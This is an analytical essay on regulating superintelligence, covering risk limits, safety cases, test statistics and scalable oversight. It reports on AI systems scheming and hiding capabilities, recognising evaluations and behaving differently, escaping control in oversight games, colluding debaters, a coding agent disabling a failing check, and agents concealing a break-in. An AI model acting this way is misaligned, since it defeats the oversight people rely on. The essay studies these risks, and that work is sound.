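More false alarms are acceptable if crossing a compute line leads to testing rather than a ban. Suppose 50 training runs a year cross the line and one of them is dangerous. Testing all 50 at $5 million each would cost $250 million, which is little compared with the cost of the runs themselves. Banning all 50 would mean giving up 49 useful systems. A low compute line is therefore better suited to compulsory notice and testing than to a ban. S. 2938 would require notice and testing only above 10²⁶ operations. Governments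 could order a stop only when a project also shows a sharp rise in dangerous skills or in automated research.

That arrangement would miss a system that became dangerous within a single training run, before anyone had tested it. Inspectors could reduce this risk by testing partly trained versions at fixed intervals, such as every doubling of compute. Scher and colleagues think nobody can rely on such tests to give warning in time, so they prefer a ban. Using several lines together helps only if they fail for different reasons. If each of three lines independently missed one dangerous project in five, fewer than one in a hundred would get past all three. But a secret project on unregistered chips would escape all of them, because nobody would measure its compute, test its skills or ask who was doing the research.

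## Stating what safe and controllable must mean

A developer that reaches a precursor threshold and wants to continue must convince a regulator that its system would be safe and controllable. The regulator can define "safe" numerically by setting the highest acceptable probability of a specific harm over a specific period. "Controllable" is harder to define because it depends on who must be able to do what to the system.

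### Safety as a probability

American regulators already set such numbers for other dangerous machines. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites two. A nuclear reactor's chance of core damage must be below 1 in 10,000 per year, and an aircraft's fatality rate must be below 1 in 100,000 per hour.

Small risks add up. If the risk is h a year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one accident in T years is:

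1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

With h at 1 in 10,000 and T at 100, this comes to about 1 per cent. The unit of time matters as much as the probability. A year has 8,760 hours, so a machine that ran day and night at the aircraft limit would have an 8 per cent chance of a fatal accident in its first year, more than 800 times the limit for reactors. AI systems run day and night, so an hourly limit that sounds strict could be far too loose. Designers of large airliners work to a much tighter limit of about one catastrophic system failure in a billion flight hours.

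The acceptable chance of failure also depends on how much harm a failure could do. Part of the reactor core at Three Mile Island melted in 1979, but the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material. Loss of control over a superintelligence could kill everyone. With about 8.3 billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 chance of that each year means 830,000 expected deaths a year. Reducing that to 83 would require an annual limit of 1 in 100 million. The computer scientist Stuart Russell favours an annual limit on the risk of extinction, by analogy with nuclear plants.

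An annual limit suits a machine that is about equally dangerous every year. A superintelligence might be most dangerous in its first weeks, so Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, prefers a single total. His "Compton constant" is the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, according to News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a copy of a Guardian report. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who approved the first nuclear test after considering the odds of a runaway fusion reaction. The report puts those odds at slightly less than one in three million, but other accounts of the same 1959 interview give three in a million, about nine times as high.

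According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, Tegmark, whose own estimate for AI is 90 per cent, wants several companies to calculate the Compton constant by an agreed method. Compton's colleagues could calculate how fast nuclei react and how fast the fireball loses heat, but nobody has similar equations for an AI's behaviour, so a company's figure would be mostly judgment. Publishing it would still be useful because critics could challenge the assumptions behind it.

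Anyone who states a total risk also has to say how many systems it covers. If 50 developers each launch a superintelligence with a 1 per cent chance of escape, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one escapes is nearly 40 per cent. To keep the total at 1 per cent, each developer would have to keep its own system's chance of escape near 1 in 5,000. A regulator should therefore set one limit for all the systems it licenses and divide that limit among them.

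Limits on individual tasks can mislead even more. At a billion tasks a day, even a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day. Most would do little harm, but if one failure in a million were catastrophic, there would be a catastrophe about every 1,000 days on average. Meeting the reactor limit at that volume would require fewer than three catastrophic failures in 10¹⁶ tasks, a rate far too low to measure by running the system and counting failures. Copies of a model also share its faults, so one unusual event, such as a market crash, could lead thousands of them to make the same mistake within an hour.

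### The case for accepting more risk

Developers might need decades to meet limits this strict, and about 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that cause most of these deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building one to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

At that rate, 62 million people die each year, or about 0.75 per cent of humanity. Suppose a superintelligence would prevent all these deaths from the day of its launch. If we count only people now alive, a year's delay is then worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points. Reducing the risk from 1 per cent to 1 in 10,000 would justify waiting about 16 months. This rough calculation overstates how many deaths a delay would cause, because new treatments take years to test and distribute,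 as Bostrom notes when he discusses systems just short of AGI.

Bostrom counts years of life instead. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so about 1,400 more years of life on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33 per cent.

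Developers can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best launch time is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the continuous rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. A result of zero or less means developers should launch at once. The table gives the formula's results for four rates of progress.

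| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch at once if the risk is below | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Delays are longest when research advances at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves nothing if research makes little progress, and a short wait is enough if it advances very quickly. Even in the last row, developers accept a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, which is 100 times the annual chance of damage to a single reactor that American regulators accept.

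The economist Charles Jones examined a related trade-off in 2024. In his model, as Bostrom summarises it, AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner decides how long to run it. That decision depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. A second car adds little to an already comfortable life, so faster growth may justify only a small risk of extinction. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner accepts much more risk.

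*A simple model of AI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from AI against other threats to humanity, such as nuclear war, that a superintelligence might remove. Waiting another year makes sense as long as that year's research raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the other threats lower humanity's chance of surviving the year. If the AI risk halves every ten years and the other threats pose a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to 1.4 per cent. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent.

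Binder also warns that people who mainly value their own survival have reason to accept more risk. On Bostrom's formula, someone with 40 years left to live would launch at a 26 per cent risk, given the same rate of progress. This is a strong reason not to let the people who run AI companies set the limit, even if they are honest about the odds.

### Replies to Bostrom

The 97 per cent figure depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one lived next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3 per cent a year and finds that it rarely leads to very long delays. But applying that rate to the simple choice between launching now and never launching lowers the cut-off to 44 per cent.

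The cut-off also depends on age. With the same discount rate, it is about 87 per cent for someone with five years left to live and 34 per cent for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy. This difference weakens the comparison with surgery, because patients accept the risk for themselves, whereas a company that launches a superintelligence also imposes the risk on people who would refuse it.

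In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objects that the calculation omits much of what people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replies that he examined one moral perspective, which he doesn't consider the whole truth, and that concern for children favours delay while concern for elderly parents favours speed. He leaves out people not yet born. Including them can reverse the result, as he argued in 2003, because even a very long delay may then be worthwhile if it slightly reduces the risk of extinction.

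Bostrom adds in the discussion that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future. Another participant replies that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about extinction. The reply is sound, so a limit based only on the life expectancy of living people is too loose for most voters.

Other participants point out that the calculation treats extinction as the worst outcome, although a small group controlling a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. They also ask why Bostrom says so little about ordinary research on ageing. He agrees that progress in that research would justify a longer wait, but notes that progress has been slow so far.

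Bostrom advises moving quickly until AGI is possible, then pausing briefly before deploying it. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the actual system. The 2025 statement would rule out such a pause for superintelligence, because it would ban development itself. Bostrom thinks a rule that permits AGI only after it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but he doubts that anyone can write the criteria precisely enough. He also warns that a ban could drive research into secret or military programmes, or become permanent.

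Pausing once the system is finished but still in the laboratory is safe only if its developers can contain it, which remains in doubt. The argument for a late pause is therefore much stronger for systems somewhat below superintelligence, which researchers can study with less at stake. A legislature has to decide how much risk people should bear, though scientists can estimate how that risk falls with time.

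### Control, and who has it

The 2025 statement requires control as well as safety, so even a very low risk would not be enough to satisfy it. To oversee a system, people must find out what it is doing early enough to act. To correct it, they must be able to change its goals or behaviour without the system evading the change. To shut it down, they must be able to stop every copy. An AI that ran a national electricity grid could be transparent and obedient yet practically impossible to switch off, because doing so would cut power to the country's hospitals. A test of control must therefore cover society's dependence on the system as well as the system's behaviour.

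The definition also has to specify who is in control. Carlsmith, a philosopher, imagines a dictator who puts an AI general in charge of the army. If the general invades a neighbouring country as the dictator intended, it has not escaped anyone's control, even though the invasion harms the people who live there. A regulator could reduce this danger by separating the power to stop a system from the power to direct it. Several independent bodies could each halt a superintelligence, but any major new use would need all of them to agree. This would cause some needless stoppages, but it would make it harder for one person to gain control of everything.

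Carlsmith's essay opens a series called *How do we solve the alignment problem?* An AI goes rogue, in his terms, when it seeks power in ways that neither its users nor its designers intended, for example by resisting shutdown or lying about its abilities. Loss of control happens when rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. He distinguishes three ways to prevent it:

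- People avoid the alignment problem if they never build superintelligent agents.
- They handle it if they build such agents but can use them safely only for limited tasks, such as mathematical research, or under severe restrictions.
- They solve it if they can also draw safely on the agents' main abilities.

A ban avoids the problem. The other two outcomes might both meet the 2025 statement's conditions, so a developer would not have to show that its system was safe for every purpose. The developer could apply for permission to run a superintelligence that stays inside a sealed facility and only proves theorems.

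Carlsmith deliberately sets a modest standard. He does not require a solution to let people safely build ever more capable AI, to prevent loss of control for all time, or even to guarantee safety for the next few decades. For example, one company might have a safe superintelligence while a careless competitor's AI was already spreading. He accepts this because people would then have safe, superhuman help with the remaining dangers. A regulator cannot accept it so easily, because the words "will be done" in the 2025 statement also cover the careless competitor.

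Safety in Carlsmith's sense can also come from a combination of limits on what an AI can do and good motives. A system that nobody could stop could count as safe if it would never misuse its power. But he thinks developers should keep the ability to correct and shut down their systems. A legal definition of "controllable" should require that ability, because nobody can yet inspect an AI's motives reliably.

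### Ordinary misbehaviour and loss of control

S. 2938, the testing bill before the U.S. Congress, defines a loss-of-control scenario far more broadly than Carlsmith does. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which meets the definition. The examples in the table are invented.

| Behaviour listed in the bill | A case that might count |
|---|---|
| Acting contrary to instructions or programming | A chatbot writes 150 words when the user asked for 100 |
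| Deviating from rules set by designers or operators | A sales assistant offers a bigger discount than the shop allows |
| Altering rules or safety constraints without authorisation | A coding agent turns off a check that keeps failing |
| Operating beyond its intended scope | A bank's chatbot gives medical advice |
| Pursuing goals other than the intended ones | A game-playing program collects bonus points and never finishes the race |
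| Subverting oversight or shutdown | An agent deletes the record of what it did |
| Otherwise behaving unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity" | An AI releases a pathogen |

Harm appears only in the last item. A court might infer from the word "otherwise" that the first six also involve harm to humanity, but their plain wording covers faults that AI users put up with every day. A provider could have many such loss-of-control scenarios a day and still be able to switch its system off.

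A list this broad does less damage in S. 2938 than it would in a ban, because the bill uses it to define the incidents whose likelihood government testers must measure. The bill also counts attempts, since small failures give warning of large ones. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason. The bill separately defines "scheming behavior" as deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding true capabilities. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and tried to conceal it would qualify under several headings.

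No system ever built would pass the list if it were used to test whether a superintelligence is controllable. A regulator needs at least three grades of failure, each with its own limit on how often it may happen. Ordinary disobedience, which the operator can correct, could be fairly common. A temporary loss of control, in which an AI resists correction for hours or days before people stop it, should be rare enough that every case can be investigated. Permanent loss of control needs the strictest limit, because nobody can learn from it and try again.

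### Whether control is mathematically impossible

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2016) argues that no one can build a perfect safeguard against a superintelligence. It derives this from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell for every other program whether it will stop.

The argument works by contradiction. Suppose a checker could correctly determine whether any program would harm people. For any harmless program T, we could write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful. The new program would harm people if and only if T stops, so running the checker on it would show whether T stops. Turing showed that no method can do this for every T, so no such checker can exist. A superintelligence could in principle run any program, so no containment system could always recognise when to intervene.

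The proof is sound but covers less than the paper's title suggests. It concerns a checker that must be right about all possible programs, whereas engineers can choose to build a program whose behaviour they can prove. For example, they can prove that a program that counts to 100 and then ends will stop, even though Turing showed that no general method can decide whether every program stops. Engineers have proved much more substantial properties of real software, including the core of the seL4 operating system. A regulator could refuse every system that came without a proof, which would be consistent with the theorem but would exclude many harmless programs.

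The theorem also rules out only a perfect checker, whereas a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year allows for some error. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee, and that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a nuclear war. They doubt that people can have the same practical confidence in a superintelligence, because a system that learns and adapts is harder to predict. Their doubt is reasonable, since a superintelligence, unlike a phone app, might search for gaps in its safeguards.

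The greater obstacles to proving that a superintelligence is safe are practical. A proof needs an exact statement of what the system must never do, and nobody has defined "harm people" mathematically. Nor can anyone yet derive the combined behaviour of the enormous number of learned parameters in today's leading models. Unlike the halting problem, which no method could overcome, both difficulties might be overcome with better methods.

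The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy instead claims that control may work for a while but cannot last. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to reconstruct his reasoning from a podcast interview. He compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. AI systems keep improving and will eventually modify themselves, he argues, so to guarantee safety, people would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance if a mistake destroys humanity. He adds that formal verification never reaches complete certainty, and that a self-modifying system could store parts of its code elsewhere, where a proof about the original code would not cover them.

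The comparison with perpetual motion is weak, since the laws of thermodynamics forbid such a machine and no known law forbids safe software. People also don't need software with no bugs, only a design in which no likely combination of bugs is fatal. The argument is still right that any constant risk, however small, makes disaster nearly certain over a long enough time. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the cumulative chance of disaster passes one half after about 6,900 years.

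But the risk need not stay constant. If it is 0.1 per cent in the first decade and halves each decade after that, the total over all future time is only 0.2 per cent. Lasting safety is therefore possible if people keep improving safeguards faster than new dangers arise. Self-modification is the main threat to that condition. A regulator could require developers to get separate approval for each substantially modified version, but this would not protect against an AI that could change itself in secret.

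Koçak and colleagues compare Yampolskiy's reasoning with that of Yann LeCun, who expects countermeasures to keep pace. He thinks personal AI assistants will filter out manipulation much as spam filters block junk mail, and that breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting lead. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people can recover from its failures. Evidence could in principle settle both points. Yampolskiy's argument is a good reason to deny that anyone can guarantee permanent safety, but it doesn't show that a particular system would exceed a stated level of risk over a stated period.

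### The dispute over permanent control

Even if people could keep control of a superintelligence indefinitely, they might choose to give up some of that control. Dean Ball, who criticized the 2025 statement and has since become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, raised this issue in a Harvard lecture in October 2026. He described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over more and more of the running of governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said insiders share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they like it.

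The argument became public on 25 November, when Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents use the example of self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had recently spoken against giving up human control, without naming Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

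Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will, as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and he distinguishes AI that governs people from AI that carries out a task, such as driving a car. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that he did not address his earlier remarks.

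Five days later, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they describe human control as a reason both to build AI and to restrict it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they warn even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it vastly exceeded human understanding. A company confident in its alignment methods might therefore still want a cap. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit or who would enforce it.

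The three executives' public positions are closer than the headlines suggest, since none now says that AI should govern and none objects to every kind of delegation. The remaining dispute is whether people should keep the final say when that makes outcomes worse. Suppose that an AI makes one fatal error in 10,000 diagnoses, and that doctors with the power to overrule it raise the figure to three. If doctors keep that power, two more people die in every 10,000 cases. Better test results cannot resolve the disagreement over whether to keep it, because someone who values control only as protection against faulty AI would give it up once the AI had proved itself, while someone who thinks that people have a right to govern themselves would keep it and accept the deaths, at least in some areas of life.

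Carlsmith does not count a voluntary transfer of power as loss of control, and he leaves open whether people should eventually make one. He adds that if AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, some kinds of human control over them could be unjust. But he points out that an AI already in charge of the police or a laboratory's security would find it much easier to go rogue later. The 2025 statement makes no exception for consent. If people freely handed power to a superintelligence and could never take it back, the system would no longer be controllable, however well it behaved.

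A regulator can let people delegate decisions to AI without settling the moral question, by requiring that people be able to reverse the delegation. Self-driving cars would pass this test at first, because a legislature could ban them next month and people would drive themselves. They might fail it forty years later, if few adults still knew how to drive. People can lose control this way without any AI seizing it or anyone voting to give it up. Airlines have pilots practise flying by hand so that they can take over when the automation fails. Regulators could likewise require the operators of an AI-run power grid or hospital to run it without the AI for a few days each year, and revoke their licence if they no longer can.

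## Weighing the evidence that a superintelligence would be safe

A regulator who limits risk needs evidence that a planned system would stay below the limit. In other dangerous industries, the company that wants to run a system presents this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and carmakers and healthcare providers have since adopted them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

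### How a safety case works

Lee, Zhu and colleagues define the three parts of a safety case in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). The claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. The evidence is a set of facts, such as test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI to recommend drug doses and claims that the AI will not recommend a fatal one. As evidence, the hospital reports that the AI made 10,000 recommendations from old patient records and that pharmacists found no fatal doses among them. The argument is that future patients will resemble past ones. A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the case, such as finding that every record came from an adult when the hospital also treats children. In response, the hospital can test the AI on children's records, narrow its claim to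 adults, or estimate the remaining risk and ask the regulator to accept it.

Engineers developed this method for systems designed to a specification, such as railway signals, but AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may also update a model without telling the organisations that use it. A case for one version may therefore not cover the next.

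Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases start too late. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout development, and test flights are only one check. AI developers tend to finish a model, search it for dangerous behaviour and argue that it is safe because they found none. Under a ban on development, there would be no finished model to search, so the developer would have to predict the system's behaviour from its design, its training and the record of earlier models, and then test the prediction as training went on.

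### Which arguments survive rising capability

Researchers distinguish three kinds of argument for an AI's safety, which *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) traces to two papers from 2024:

- Inability: the AI could not cause the harm even if it tried.
- Control: the AI might try, but people and safeguards would stop it.
- Alignment: the AI could cause the harm, but it won't.

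A superintelligence would by definition outperform people at the tasks that make people dangerous, so the argument that it is safe because it is unable to cause harm fails. Control arguments assume that human testers can find attacks at least as good as any the AI could devise. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that testers will struggle to justify this assumption once AI systems are comparable to human experts.

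A case that a superintelligence is safe must therefore rest on the system's goals, on a design that limits it however clever it becomes, or on a mathematical proof. The argument that a system is unable to cause harm is the easiest to test, so the most detailed attempt at it shows how much work the harder arguments would need.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind argued that their model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument had two premises and a conclusion:

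1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, a working knowledge of what it is and how people are using it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and published the tests so others could use them.

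Six outside reviewers then spent about a day a week on the case for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) praises the case as clearer than most public justifications for releasing a model, but reports faults in every part.

The claim was too vague to check. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain software on billions of devices. The reviewers also could not tell whether the case had influenced the decision to release the model.

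DeepMind based the first premise on an analogy with human employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to commit sabotage. Barrett and colleagues answer with two failures that involved no stealth. In July 2024, one faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty trading software.

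These examples are weaker than they look. Both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. They do show that a single bad change can get past ordinary checks, and an AI could make such a change on purpose. Société Générale is a better example, though the reviewers mention it only in passing. The French bank lost €4.9 billion in 2008 through a trader who had deliberately hidden his positions, and he was not among the world's most skilled deceivers.

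*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* criticises the same kind of premise on methodological grounds. Safety engineers usually list the ways a system could cause harm and then show that they have dealt with each. An argument that starts by asserting that all harm requires stealth and awareness omits this list.

The tests were also narrower than their number suggests. Nine of the eleven awareness tests measured essentially the same thing: whether the model noticed that it had to change a settings file to finish a task. The reviewers thought that only two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful support. In one of the others, current models swayed people's decisions undetected 35 to 56 per cent of the time, which is little evidence that they can't do it. DeepMind also mostly tested the model by itself, whereas employees would use it with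 tools, stored memories and information about their work, which can supply knowledge it lacked in the tests.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that the results give moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities these tests measured, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real use. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the developer's bias in its own favour, so their list of faults isn't a balanced estimate of the danger, and nothing in it shows that the model was dangerous. But DeepMind had chosen the easiest kind of argument, for a model far below superintelligence, and expected it to hold only for immediate successors within four months. During those months the company was trying to improve planning and other abilities whose absence the case relied on.

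### How many trials a low failure rate requires

Small risks add up over trials just as they do over years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA, apply the same formula to software. If a system fails in a share p of all trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester sets p at one in a million and this chance at 0.95:

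n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3 million

The system must pass all three million trials. If it fails once, the number of trials needed rises to about 4.7 million. With 1,000 copies running in parallel, three million trials would take three weeks if each lasted ten minutes, and 57 years if each were a week-long project.

An annual limit is harder still to verify. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year takes about 30,000 years of operation without failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result by a different route. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system and then sees it run without failure for a time t₀, the probability that it will run for a further time t is:

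t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Judged only on its record, a system that has run perfectly for one year has a 50 per cent chance of another perfect year and a 9 per cent chance of ten more. Its chance of a perfect next year reaches 99.99 per cent only after about 10,000 perfect years. An observer with good independent reasons to trust the system needs less testing, but their confidence then rests mostly on those reasons.

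Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests practical. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that doubt then shifts to the test equipment and whether it detects failures. If the scoring program misses half of all failures at random, the tester needs six million trials instead of three million. If it always misses one kind of failure, such as a subtly false explanation, no number of trials will reveal it.

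### Why trials of one model are not independent

Testers often produce large numbers of trials by varying a much smaller set of scenarios. Suppose they write 1,000 scenarios and make 3,000 versions of each by changing names, dates and wording. If the model behaves the same way in every version of a scenario, they have run only 1,000 independent trials, enough to show a failure rate below 0.3 per cent.

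A weaker resemblance also matters. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as follows, where m is the number of versions of each scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Even if ρ is only 0.01, the three million trials count for about 97,000 independent trials, which would put the limit near 1 in 32,000. Trials can also share conditions that testers overlook. A system tested entirely in peacetime may behave differently in a war, and testers couldn't learn this from any of the three million results.

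Butler and Finelli were mainly concerned with whether programs fail independently. Engineers had hoped to reach extreme reliability by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, both will fail on the same input only once in a million. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

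Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose all the failures occur in the hardest 1 per cent of inputs, where each version fails one time in ten. Each version still fails once in 1,000 inputs overall, but the two fail together once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Copies of a single AI share all their learned parameters, so developers have even less reason to expect them to fail independently. The same applies, to a lesser degree, when one AI checks another trained on much the same data.

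### Models that recognise tests

A test is informative only if the system behaves as it would in real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that leading AI models can often recognise an evaluation. Their benchmark measures how reliably each model tells tests from ordinary use, and how easy each test is to recognise. It includes evaluations from recent system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models.

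Suppose a model recognises 99 per cent of tests and behaves well whenever it does. Only 30,000 of the three million trials then provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, which is enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 but not below 1 in a million. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no such evidence. A superintelligence would presumably be better than any human at spotting the small differences between a staged task and a real one.

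Models that recognise a test do not necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of 25 models, only five of which had a compliance gap of more than 1 per cent between the two settings. It also cites a 2026 study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked on being in a test. These findings are reassuring about most present models, but a gap of just under 1 per cent would still be nearly 10,000 times a limit of one in a million. Most of the research has also used only English.

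Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by using records of real tasks. That helps as long as the model can't tell the tests from real use.

### Extrapolating from weaker systems

All the evidence about AI safety comes from systems that still fall short of people in important ways. In a conversation with Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, said he expects a "phase shift" when AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them. All of today's data comes from before that point.

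He gave an example from DeepMind in about 2022. Researchers had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks, and it did so fairly well. When they then trained it to write poetry, this good behaviour did not carry over, and it readily wrote racist poems.

Irving also described the opposing view, which he attributes to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, that a larger model trained on many examples of good behaviour will generalise them correctly. He says the two debated this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Irving accepts that more capable models may generalise better. Today's assistants do apply their training to many requests that no one anticipated, which is evidence for Amodei's view. But Sparrow's researchers could see the mistake at once by reading the poems. With a superintelligence, people might be unable to recognise a mistake, or to correct it if they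 did.

Irving says the leading companies plan to combine training in good character, AI systems that help supervise other AI systems, and close monitoring. He thinks this might work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will.

### Overseers weaker than what they oversee

If people cannot judge a superintelligence directly, they might use a slightly weaker AI that they already trust to help check a stronger one, which would then help check one stronger still. Engels and colleagues estimated how well such a chain would work by having language models play four games in which one model acts as overseer and another tries to defeat it. They then calculated the chance that the overseers would succeed against a system 400 points stronger on a general rating scale. In chess ratings, a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven.

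| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Code inspection | Find a deliberate fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Prevent a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The chance falls further as the gap widens. Even the figure for debate is poor, since a judge could be right half the time in a single two-sided debate by tossing a coin. Adding steps to the chain makes each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. If ten steps each work 95 per cent of the time, all ten succeed only 60 per cent of the time.

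The results differ between games. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost no advantage over the judges. Irving's comparison with US President Lyndon Johnson may explain why. As Senate majority leader, Johnson would wait for opponents to leave the chamber and then call a vote. A rival who understood the trick equally well could have pointed it out, and the Senate could have changed the rule. Debate works this way only if the two AI systems really oppose each other, but they might cooperate to mislead the judge.

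These percentages indicate the size of the problem, but they are not forecasts, because a simulated escape is also very different from a real one and losing a game is not a catastrophe. By the usual rating formula, an overseer who must win 9,999 contests in 10,000 needs an advantage of about 1,600 points in that contest. Developers would have to find forms of oversight that heavily favour the weaker overseer, much as checking a proof is easier than finding one.

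### Reading a system's goals

Behavioural tests cannot show whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or has it and doesn't use it, as Barrett and colleagues observe. Interpretability research might show this, because it examines the computations inside a model. If researchers find an internal pattern that they think represents an intention to deceive, they can alter it and see whether the model's behaviour changes as they expect. If it does, they have stronger evidence for their interpretation than a correlation would provide.

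Finding one goal is much easier than showing that there are no others. Suppose experts think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new system has a dangerous hidden goal. An interpretability method detects such goals 95 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of safe systems. If it finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal falls to:

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 1.3%

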